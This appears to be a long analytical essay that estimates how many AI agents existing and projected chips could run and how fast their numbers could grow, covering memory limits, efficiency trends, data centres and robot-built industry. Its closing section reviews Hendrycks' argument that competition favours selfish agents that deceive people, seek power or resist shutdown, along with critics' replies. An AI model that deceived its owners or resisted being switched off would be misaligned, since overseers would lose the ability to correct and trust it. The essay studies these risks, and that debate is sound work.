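Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, therefore start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip. A shortage of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. A GB300 has about 288 GB, so a billion gigabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million chips.

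They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. They counted as one agent a single session that never stops running, on the kind of model that powers Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the full report behind their article, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, gives 33 to 171 million agents at once for leading models. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model that anybody can download. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

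Leading developers don't publish how much memory their models use, which makes the first figure much harder to estimate than the second. Epoch AI's results, which use the cost of an hour of an agent's work as one input, imply that one leading agent takes up as much hardware as 11 to 58 DeepSeek agents. At 57.5 DeepSeek agents per chip, the number in NVIDIA's benchmark, the whole stock would be about 33 million chips, and each would run one to five leading agents.

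Many of those chips don't exist yet, and Li and Bye warn that slow construction of data centres could delay their use. The count also assumes that every chip runs agents, but companies need many of their chips for training and experiments. In 2025, OpenAI used about 44% of its computing capacity to run models.

Epoch AI's earlier work on Kimi K2.6 allows a rough count of the agents that existing chips could run. At the end of 2025 the world had 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that these chips, running Kimi K2.6, could generate 20 billion tokens a second for users with 8,000 tokens of context, but only 500 million for users with 128,000. At the assumed minimum of 35 tokens a second per user, they could serve at most 570 million short conversations at once, or 14 million agents with long contexts, a 40-fold reduction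 due to context length alone.

### Why the counts are so far apart

| Method | Hardware | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's operations | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 116,000 brains, running nonstop |
| Tokens, at the speed of human thought | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 80 million workers |
| Tokens, from METR's tasks | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 2.4–24 million workers |
| Memory, leading models | Shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | 33–171 million sessions |
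| Memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | 1.9 billion sessions |

Part of the gap arises because the first three rows cover the chips on which one company ran its models, while the last two cover three years of worldwide chip production. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's stock of chips also grew quickly. Denain and colleagues put it at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in autumn 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives 1.7 million for the end of that year.

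The first three rows, though, differ by a factor of almost 700 on identical hardware, entirely because of different guesses about how much computation, or how many tokens, equals a day of human work.

A session can run for all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a full-time employee works. Li and Bye calculate that the leading agents could supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents as many as 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

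### Why a running copy is not a worker

Hours are a poor measure of work if the agent can't do the job. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find background information, use software tools and meet the same standards as a human employee. There were 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026). The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

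The conclusion was the same for newer models. In November, Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index of general capabilities.

An agent that scores 65% can save much less than 65% of the labour. If a third of what a report needs is missing or wrong, somebody has to find the faults before fixing them, which can take nearly as long as writing the report. Eleven tasks from a single research organisation are a small sample, but a broader test also suggests that agents' work usually falls short of a professional's. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, from architecture to video, and human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. In Center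 for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared.

Counting each session as one worker understates what agents contribute on work they can do well. A session that produces 35 tokens a second writes about four times as fast as a person thinks, and it doesn't stop at night. A session might do several people's work in one occupation and be unable to do the work in another, so no single conversion factor will turn sessions into workers.

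Adding more copies to the same project can also bring diminishing returns. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that after 88 hours the agents had a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If every agent worked the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, about as much as 440 people work in a year.

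In a smaller search by Anthropic, about 950 Claude agents went through DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents worked at most 20,000 hours in total, or ten working years for one person.

It isn't clear how much of either result the agents achieved by themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, considered the enzyme discovery essentially the same as his former team's unpublished finding, and thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

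Both projects were unusually well suited to copying. A mathematician can try thousands of approaches at once if a computer checks every proof, and a database is easy to divide into parts. Research plans can't be checked automatically in the same way, so if agents wrote a thousand of them, somebody would have to read them all. Even the larger project used only 0.03% of the 33 million agents at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

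### Earlier forecasts of copy numbers

People were predicting such numbers well before any agent could work for 88 hours. In 2022 Karnofsky estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He reasoned that training takes far more computation than running a single copy.

Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. The computation used to train a model on $D$ tokens can therefore produce about $3D$ tokens once the model is trained. If $D$ is 30 trillion, that is 90 trillion tokens. At 240,000 tokens per day of human thought, this equals 375 million days, or 1.5 million working years. Karnofsky's number was much higher largely because he expected human-level AI to need a far bigger training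 run.

*Counting AGIs* (2024) collected several forecasts of this kind. One was that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words a second, for a total of roughly 350 billion tokens a day. By autumn 2025, OpenAI's models were producing about 55 times as many tokens a day, on a much larger stock of chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected that by about 2027 a company could run millions of copies of a model on the chips used to train it, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

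*Counting AGIs* based its estimates on the compute used for a single training run, on the grounds that competition or national security would keep a company from getting much more. This may be too cautious, because a company that earned money from every extra agent would have a strong reason to rent chips from any willing supplier.

The most detailed forecast came from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Its *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. This would take 6% of the company's compute, mostly on chips designed for running models. Each copy would produce 500 words a second, for a total of around 670 million tokens a second. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year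 for such AI, and that their median estimates were later.

The forecasts of copy numbers look reasonable in 2026. A company with a tenth of the hardware in Epoch AI's count could run 3 to 17 million leading agents, which fits Amodei's "millions". But all of these forecasts except the one about GPT-4 concerned copies at least as capable as a person. The agents that did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees in November were not yet the workers Karnofsky and Amodei had in mind.

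### When there are more chips than uses

Plentiful chips may still run few agents if demand for agents is low. Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, makes separate estimates from demand and supply. He counts only AI systems whose visible agency, personality and intelligence make them natural candidates for moral consideration, which is a narrower class than all running copies. It might include an AI companion that somebody talks to for years, but probably not an agent that sorts invoices overnight. Shiller bases the demand estimate on how many people he predicts will adopt each possible use, and the supply estimate on the projected production and efficiency of AI chips, whatever people use them for.

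Demand is more likely than compute to limit the number of AI companions. If all eight billion people on Earth talked to one for an hour a day, an average of 330 million conversations would be going on at once. That is about a sixth of the 1.9 billion sessions that Li and Bye think efficient models could support.

Demand for working agents has no such obvious limit, because one person can use many. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on AI. That buys 25 million tokens from a cheaper model or about 5 million tokens of a leading model's output, which is 20 days of human thought by Denain and colleagues' measure. Employees at Meta used about a million tokens each a day. If every programmer who uses AI daily used between 1 million and 25 million tokens a day, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The chips of late 2025 could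 supply between 500 million and 20 billion a second. Demand was growing faster than supply, so Epoch AI thought a shortage was likely, especially for agents with long contexts.

By October, Li and Bye were asking instead whether there might be too many agents. They calculated that selling only a fifth of the compute at current prices would bring AI companies $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would pay for 19% to 38% of that fifth at the same prices.

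Lower prices would attract more customers, but an agent's price is only part of the cost of using it, because people have to choose its tasks and check the results. As long as the best models fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, companies may run out of people to check the work before they run out of chips.

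## How fast can the number of copies grow?

Any estimate of how many agents the world's chips could run goes out of date within months. Companies keep buying more chips, and engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer. But people also keep choosing larger models and longer reasoning, which reduce the number of agents the same chips can run.

### The accounting rule

Let $C$ be the computing capacity of all the chips that run agents, and let $D$ be the compute that one agent would need with today's software. Let $E$ be the efficiency of later software, which starts at 1 and doubles whenever an agent of the same ability needs half as much compute. The chips can then run

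$$N = \frac{C\,E}{D}$$

agents, and the growth rates combine as

$$g_N = g_C + g_E - g_D$$

The number of copies grows at the rate of chip capacity, plus the rate of efficiency, minus the rate at which each agent's needs rise. (A quantity that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. With yearly multiples such as "threefold", one multiplies and divides instead of adding and subtracting.)

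The chip capacity available to agents grows when companies install more or faster chips, or switch chips from training models to running agents. Efficiency improves when engineers, for example, compress the key-value cache or train a small model to imitate a large one. An agent needs more capacity when somebody picks a bigger model, gives it more text to process or lets it reason for longer.

Suppose chip capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for 2019 to early 2025, and efficiency improves threefold a year. The number of agents of a fixed ability then grows 2.3 × 3 = 6.9-fold a year. It doubles every ln 2 / ln 6.9 = 0.36 years, or a little over four months.

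Now suppose the compute needed for each new agent also triples every year, because people want more capable agents. This cancels the gain in efficiency, so the number of copies grows only as fast as the number of chips, doubling about every 10 months. That is still 20 times as fast as the Hutterite population was growing in 1950.

### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Newer estimates of chip growth are higher than 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and threefold in 2025. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

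| Yearly growth in chip capacity | Doubling time, same ability | Doubling time, each agent needs 3 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 4.3 months | 10 months |
| 2.5-fold | 4.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 3.3-fold | 3.6 months | 7.0 months |

The middle row is probably the best guide to the next year or two. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total computing power of all existing chips, the stock, has grown faster, tripling in 2025, because sales rose about sixfold in 2023, when there were few older chips to add to. If sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. If the stock tripled in 2025 on sales 2.7 times those of 2024, and sales now grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

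Sales also come in bursts. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. This was more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

Computing power may be the wrong measure of capacity for agents, though, because they often run out of memory first. Using an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, Jason Li of Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that pace the number of agents would double every five and a half months, even without better software. That pace may not last, since memory can outgrow computing power only until computing power becomes the bottleneck. In May, Epoch AI estimated that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold,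 and expected the slower of the two to limit growth in the long run.

### Wear as a death rate

Chips fail and grow obsolete, so the stock has deaths as well as births. If companies install chips at a rate $F$ and a fraction $\delta$ of the stock drops out each year, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = F - \delta C$$

If a chip lasts five years on average, $\delta$ is 0.2. When $F$ grows steadily at a rate $g$, the stock approaches $F/(g+\delta)$ and also grows at $g$. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, $g$ is 0.92, so wear makes the stock about 18% smaller than it would be without wear but doesn't slow its growth. The stock is mostly young, as the Hutterite population was in 1950. At this rate of growth, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old.

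Wear would matter much more if sales stopped growing. The stock would then level off at about five years' worth of sales. If sales stopped entirely, nearly a fifth of the stock would wear out every year, whereas a human population that stopped having children would take decades to shrink that much.

An owner may also scrap a chip that still works. In Epoch AI's data, an Nvidia A100 draws 400 watts and has about a third of the computing power of an H100, which draws 700 watts. A company short of electricity can therefore get 1.8 times as much computing from the same supply by replacing its A100s with H100s.

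### What falling prices reveal about efficiency

Efficiency is harder to measure than chip capacity because developers rarely publish how much compute their models use, but prices give an indirect estimate. In *The plunging price of thought*, published in September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They found no period in which electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing became cheaper so quickly.

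Using 13 as the growth of $E$ would overstate how fast copies multiply. With chips growing 2.3-fold, it would give 30-fold growth in copies a year, or a doubling every two and a half months. Part of the price fall comes from cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. $C$ already includes those better chips, so using 13 would count them twice. Prices also fall when competition cuts the seller's profit, which doesn't free any chips.

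Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They collected prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Finally, they divided out the fall in hardware prices, which they took to be 30% a year.

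The table below breaks down their figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and for practice problems for AIME, a school mathematics competition. In each row, the first number is roughly the product of the last three.

| Benchmark | Total yearly price fall | Algorithms | Cheaper hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

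The totals differ by a factor of two, but the part due to algorithms is almost the same, so threefold is a reasonable value for the growth of $E$. The data are limited, though, and the 90% confidence interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. If chips grow 2.3-fold, the number of fixed-ability agents would double every three to seven months.

The estimate also covers only models that improved on the best combination of price and score available at the time. When Gundlach and colleagues included every downloadable model, they found no algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond, which they attribute to many developers caring about other things, such as speed. The narrower sample seems right for copying, since anybody who wants a million agents will choose the cheapest model that can do the work.

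Emberson and Roodman's larger figure allows for somewhat faster progress. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove the 49% for hardware gives 8.7. Removing the effect of competition as well, using the two values in the table, gives between 3.5 and 7.5. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different benchmarks and dates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the inference figure with gains in training and finds them close. For example, the compute needed to recognise images at a fixed accuracy has halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain a year. But the paper also cites an analysis in which training efficiency rose 6,930-fold from 2012 to 2023, and changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700. The remaining changes account for a factor of only about 2.6 over those eleven years. Somebody who wants many copies of a small, simple agent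 may therefore benefit much less than somebody who runs leading models. Similarly, in Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

### Why the best agents may not multiply as quickly

A given level of ability gets cheaper every year, but the most capable models are getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held a benchmark's record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. New record-holders were often larger and generated many more tokens before answering.

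This increase already accounts for efficiency gains, so it replaces both $E$ and $D$ in the accounting rule. At the low end, the cost of a task triples each year while each dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing, so a task needs 4.3 times as much computing. Even with the world's chip capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, the number of tasks it could do with the best model would fall by about a quarter a year. At the high end, the number would fall by almost nine-tenths a year.

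That seems too pessimistic as a forecast for agents. Each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, too few for a reliable trend. Longer thinking also reduces the number of finished tasks more than the number of agents running at once. An agent that thinks ten times as long about a question uses ten times as much compute on it, but it is still one running agent, although its cache keeps growing.

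The 10-month case is best read as one in which the agents' owners choose to use all the gains from better software to make each agent more capable. They could instead run three times as many agents of last year's ability. For routine work such as sorting invoices, they would have little reason to make each agent more capable, and the number of agents could double every four months.

### Taking over chips and building them

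These growth rates apply to all agents together. A single lineage can grow much faster for a short time by taking over chips that already run something else. Loading a model onto a free rack takes minutes, and many racks can load it at once, so a company could move most of its chips to a new model within hours. If the model started on 1% of them, its numbers would grow about 100-fold, assuming each copy needed the same hardware throughout. The same growth would take almost four years if it came from increasing the number of chips 3.3-fold a year.

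This is more like a state absorbing its neighbours than a family having children. But it can happen only once, and after that the lineage grows no faster than its owner adds chips.

OpenAI, for example, used 56% of its computing capacity for training and research in 2025. Switching all of that capacity to running agents would have let it run about 2.3 times as many, the same increase as one year's growth in chips at the older rate. At the end of that year it had roughly a ninth of the world's capacity, so acquiring the rest would have multiplied its own about ninefold.

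A company can also gain on its rivals by outbidding them for new chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, or about fourfold a year. The world's capacity grew threefold in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share of the world's chips rises by a third each year. Part of its growth therefore comes from getting new chips that other companies would otherwise have bought.

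### What limits the supply of new chips

Building a data centre takes much longer than copying an agent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the building time for a one-gigawatt site at about 2.1 years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they grow more than sixfold in 2.1 years. Builders therefore have to plan for far more chips than customers are buying when construction starts, and if demand rises suddenly, it can exceed the supply of sites for a couple of years.

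So far, construction has kept up fairly well. Since mid-2024 the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months, and since August 2024 its computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

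Neither financing nor customer demand seemed to be the main obstacle in 2026. In August, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to stop leading developers from getting more compute in the near term. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Its November overview of AI chips described demand as greater than supply.

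For now, the shortage is therefore probably of chips, their memory, and data centres with enough power. Memory bandwidth is the tightest of these limits for agents with long contexts. It is harder to tell whether chips or data centres limit growth more, because Epoch AI's sales figures include chips not yet installed in a data centre.

However, money could soon become the obstacle. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to spend more on investment by the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment had already doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026.

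The present pace of growth can't continue for very long. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, 56% more than a year earlier. If chips keep getting 49% more cost-effective each year, spending has to grow by about 68% a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold annually. At that rate, annual spending on chips alone would reach a tenth of the present world economy in seven or eight years.

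A calculation based on electricity gives a slightly earlier date. AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, while the world's power stations produce roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year and its computing grew about fourfold each year, so its computing per watt rose by about a third a year. If all AI chips improve at that rate, increasing computing 2.5-fold each year would require 1.9 times as much power each year. AI chips' power use would then reach a tenth of today's electricity supply in under six years.

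### If machines build the machines

Those calculations treat the world economy and its power supply as fixed. If robots could build chip factories, power stations and more robots, the supply could grow much faster than it does with human labour. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how quickly such an economy could double, assuming that AI can do all the work humans do at a competitive cost and that no other technology improves.

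His method uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Together with figures on equipment, the tables show what it takes to expand every industry at once. The idea is easiest to see with a single industry that makes its own machines. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up $a$ dollars of materials and wears out $w$ dollars of equipment, and that producing it requires a stock of equipment worth $b$ dollars. If the owners reinvest everything else, output grows at

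$$g = \frac{1 - a - w}{b}$$

With materials at 50 cents, wear at 10 cents and equipment at 80 cents, $g$ is 0.5 a year, and the industry doubles in 17 months. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries together and finds the mix of output that grows fastest. About a fifth of that mix is construction and a sixth is machinery.

An economy with human workers can't grow like this, because there wouldn't be enough people to staff the extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robot workers would ease this limit because factories can make them. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. The saved wages would cover its price in six weeks.

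His longer calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times for plants that keep their current hours and for plants that run day and night, as in wartime.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Current hours | Day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
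| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 16 months | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

Consumption slows growth more than any of the physical obstacles. The cost of robots and computers has little effect, since even a tenfold increase raises the doubling time to only about two years at current hours.

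Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, took a different approach in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They estimated how long a robot would take to earn back its cost and how long factories and machines would take to produce an equal quantity of new ones. Their results also point to a doubling time of about a year.

This growth could not begin at full speed, because much of today's economy is built for other things, such as restaurants, and little of it makes robots. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity supply, which needs a great deal of equipment, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. That first doubling could be the slowest step in increasing the number of AI agents.

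The tables count dollars, so they may miss shortages of particular parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looked for such shortages and found that most parts are plentiful. Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement, are an exception. Each humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them, so the world's entire annual output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

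New factories also take time to build, six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that manufacturers could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Denain and Rivière assume that people still run the factories and that robots don't yet help to build robots. Their numbers are the better guide to the first few years, before the growth that Binder describes might begin.

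Shortages of raw materials could slow growth, but they don't set a minimum doubling time for the economy. A common objection is that a new mine can take years to open, far longer than a robot takes to build. But builders can start eight mines now if they expect to need eight times the ore in three years. The delay still slows growth because the money and equipment in an unfinished mine produce nothing until it opens. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year delay for all buildings cuts the day-and-night growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown about fourfold, and an economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead would double in about a year and a half.

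Binder also considers work that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This calculation, like a similar one by Erdil and Besiroglu, leaves out the time it would take to retrain those workers.

The weakest point in Binder's growth rates is the assumption that AI can do everything humans can. He writes that current AI is not close to this, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. If such AI did exist, the arithmetic seems fairly robust, since it takes several pessimistic assumptions together to stretch the doubling time to three years.

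Even these fully automated economies would grow more slowly than the stock of AI chips does now. Chips can double every seven to nine months because they are a small part of a large economy, which can shift money, power and construction workers to them from other uses. American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War for the same reason. Once chips take up a large share of what the economy can spare, their numbers can grow only as fast as the economy. They would then double every one to three years if machines did all the work, and every few decades at the pace of today's economy. Faster growth in the number of agents would have to come from software that runs more of them on each chip.

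## Who decides which AI agents are copied?

Chips and power limit how many AI agents can run, but people choose which models run. Developers run their own models on chips they own or rent, and start more copies of the models that customers use most. Cloud companies sell access to models from several developers. Anyone who has downloaded a model with open weights can run it on their own hardware without asking the developer.

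Most copies start without anyone deciding on each one. When a customer sends in a task, the provider's software starts an agent on whichever chips are free. An agent with a large task may start others to help, up to a spending limit its user has set. A model's population results from a huge number of these small purchases.

The number of running copies of a model falls when customers switch to a newer one. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a model that was cheap last year soon costs several times as much as a newer one that does the same work. Eventually the developer retires the old model and uses its chips to run one that earns more. Retirement is less final than extinction, because a model with no running copies can return within minutes if somebody has kept its weights. If the weights are open, the developer can't enforce a retirement,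 since people who downloaded them can keep using the model.

### Parents, farmers and owners

Hanson compared an em deciding whether to make a copy with a parent deciding whether to have a child. Both would consider what the newcomer costs, how well it will live, and how much they would value having it around.

The owner of a trained agent has a simpler decision than parents do, because the owner pays for a copy and keeps everything it earns, whereas parents pay to raise a child who keeps the wages as an adult. An owner who could profit from another thousand copies has little reason not to make them, and can shut them all down within hours if the work runs out.

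A livestock farmer is a closer comparison, because the farmer owns the herd, chooses which animals breed and keeps the income. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, treats this control over reproduction as the test of whether a species is domesticated. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems meet it easily, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

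Calves naturally differ from their parents, so a farmer can pick the best of each generation. But because copies of a model are identical, a developer who wants something different has to train a new model or train the old one further.

### Does competition favour selfish agents?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will push AI agents away from being useful and well behaved, even if people choose which ones multiply. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since there are many different models, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers prefer some to others.

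Hendrycks then asks what sort of agent will spread fastest. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents can do everything the first's can, plus some other profitable things. They may seldom use those extra options, but on average they'll earn more, and other companies will copy them. Similar pressure favours agents that deceive people, gain power or resist being switched off. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at other people's expense, whether or not they have any intentions.

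He supports the argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the number of successors an individual leaves, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$. The first term on the right is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers differences between successors and their originals, and is zero for exact copies.

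Suppose that 10% of agents break rules whenever it pays. If they leave 1.2 times as many successors as other agents, their share rises to 11.8% in one round. If owners dislike rule-breaking and let them leave only half as many successors as other agents, the rule-breakers' share falls to 5.3%.

The equation works the same way whatever makes some agents spread faster than others. Hendrycks sees this as a strength because it lets him apply Darwin's reasoning to software, while Boudry and Friederich see it as the weak point in his argument. Wolves and sheepdogs both meet Lewontin's conditions, but many dog breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders killed dogs that attacked people. Selection in the wild usually favors selfishness, whereas breeders select for whatever traits they want. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks establishes that some kind of selection acts on AI, then draws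 conclusions that hold only for selection in the wild.

They also doubt that AI development closely resembles natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from one another, so lineages mix, and they often make in one step a large change that evolution would need many small steps to make. Above all, developers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power, two other risky technologies, in response to the concern that competition between companies might still reward dangerous products that nobody set out to breed. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators investigate every accident. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

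The airline example works well partly because the customer is on the plane and shares the risk of a crash. An agent's customer may be safe from the harm the agent does. If a company's sales agent misleads the public and brings in more money, the company has an incentive to run more copies. Hendrycks compares this with successful companies that pollute, which seems right. Nuclear power is a better example for Boudry and Friederich, since an accident would hurt many people who never bought the electricity. Making nuclear power safe took strict regulation, and they acknowledge that such regulation may be harder to write for AI because it has so many uses and is so opaque.

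Boudry and Friederich also say that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since an army could breed very lethal systems and keep full control of their reproduction. This considerably narrows their disagreement with Hendrycks. They are right that people currently select AI systems, and he is right that people competing with one another can select for traits that harm everyone else. His case is weaker for agents that pursue their own survival against their owners' wishes, because an owner would normally get rid of them.

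His argument also relies on his expectation that millions or billions of AI generations will fit into one human lifetime. Copies can certainly appear that fast, but exact copies add no variation for selection to act on. If each generation requires a new training run, and developers finish one every two months, an 80-year lifetime contains 480 generations. Briefly training an existing model further takes much less time, so the number could be far higher, though probably not in the billions while people choose the training data and check the results.

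### How well can a breeder see?

Breeders can select only for traits they notice. Hendrycks points out that a product can win customers merely by appearing useful. If nobody catches an agent's mistakes, its owner will keep copying it.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human direction. In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the three worry that even breeding could go wrong, because developers breed AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control, whereas farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as fur or milk, which didn't. They add that open weights let hobbyists, competitors and criminals do the selecting, which looks more like an ecosystem than a farm.

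Boudry replies that crops and dogs also came from thousands of independent breeders, who selected for different traits. By that reasoning, a criminal who selects an agent for fraud is also a breeder, which is a fair answer about the mechanism but offers little reassurance about the fraud. On intelligence, he notes that chess programs now far surpass every human player and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can send messages, spend money and write software.

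The main argument of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) is that people will judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that no amount of such testing can rule out a rare catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

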